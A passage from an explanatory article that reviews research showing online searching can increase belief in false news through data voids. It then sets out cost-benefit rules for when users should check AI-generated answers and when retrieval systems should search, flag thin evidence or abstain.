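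Searching made people believe false articles more often in all five experiments. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their rating to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed to false. The effect was about the same in the third experiment, where a delay gave fact-checkers months to respond.

The right-hand column shows that in the first and last experiments, searching raised belief in true articles even more than in false ones, so people may have become slightly better at telling them apart. In the other three, it raised belief in false articles more. People in those three had already committed to a rating before searching, which seems to have reduced the effect on true articles.

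The quality of the search results is a likely explanation. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable news sites. It didn't rise among those who saw only very reliable sites, but it didn't fall either. Aslett and colleagues attribute the rise to *data voids*, subjects where a search finds little credible information and several poor sources that seem to confirm one another. They caution that the comparison doesn't prove cause and effect, because people chose their own search terms.

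The wording of a search made a large difference to the results. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of that gap came from searches returning the original article, but with it excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine", a phrase reliable outlets had no reason to use. Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did.

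A smaller study found the opposite effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos after watching them and again after searching the internet. The average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, where lower means less credible. These viewers already doubted the videos before they searched, so they may have looked for reasons to reject them. The five experiments by Aslett and colleagues are much larger and deserve more weight, but the YouTube study shows that searching doesn't always backfire.

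Teachers of media literacy often recommend *lateral reading*, which means leaving a page to see what other sites say about it and its publisher. The journalism publication Nieman Lab presented the results of Aslett and colleagues as a challenge to this advice. They challenge it only partly, because participants had to judge an article's claim and weren't required to investigate its publisher. Searching for the publisher's name may avoid a data void that searching for the claim would run into, but these experiments don't show how well that works.

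### Rules for users

Checking takes time, so it makes sense only when it is likely to prevent a costly mistake. A check is worthwhile if

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of acting on the error > cost of the check

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and opening its source takes two minutes and reveals a third of errors. Opening the source saves time on average if acting on an error would waste more than an hour. If finding an independent source takes ten minutes and reveals 80% of errors, that check saves time on average if acting on an error would waste more than about two hours. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but they give a rough idea of when each check is useful.

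- **Open the cited page** when the answer depends on a detail that a model could easily misreport, such as a number, a date, a quotation or a calculation. Look for the exact claim, then for the page's date, its author and what the author would gain if readers believed it.
- **Look for a second, independent source** when an error would be expensive, when the cited page is selling something, or when the subject is so new or obscure that one person could have written everything about it. Describe the subject in ordinary words instead of pasting the answer or a distinctive phrase from it. Then check that the second source has its own evidence, such as a document, a measurement or a reporter who was there.
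- **Set the answer aside** when the cited page doesn't back it, or when the stakes are high and no independent source turns up. The claim may still be true, but the user has no good reason to act on it. A person who reads that their sore eyelids might be bixonimania should ask a doctor, not look for a third web page.

An answer that contradicts something the user knew before also deserves a second source, even if it comes with a link.

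### Rules for systems

A system should search when the text it is likely to find is right more often than the break-even share. *When Not to Trust Language Models* includes an early version of this rule, Adaptive Retrieval, which searched only if a question's subject had fewer Wikipedia page views than a threshold. The researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of question, such as those about birthplaces or film directors. With GPT-3, the best version answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Small models gained much less because they needed to search for almost everything.

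Page views are a poor guide to questions whose answers change, such as who the pope is. A system should therefore also search for recent events, prices, officeholders and anything in the user's own documents, however confident the model is.

Even when the break-even share is low, a particular search may not meet it, because the formula describes averages over many questions. On an obscure subject, the only page may be a hoax. The system should then tell the user how thin its evidence is, for example that it found the claim on one personal website. It should also warn the user when the text contradicts an answer the model is sure of, or when the publisher profits from the claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models hardly distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones, so developers can't leave judging sources to the model alone. Along with the text, they could supply the publisher's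 name, the date and any known connection between the pages.

Whether a system should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a correct answer has benefit b and a wrong one does harm c, the system should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds c / (b + c). For example, if a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should be more than 99% sure before answering. Its estimate of that chance has to account for the possibility that the source is wrong, as well as the possibility that the model misread it.
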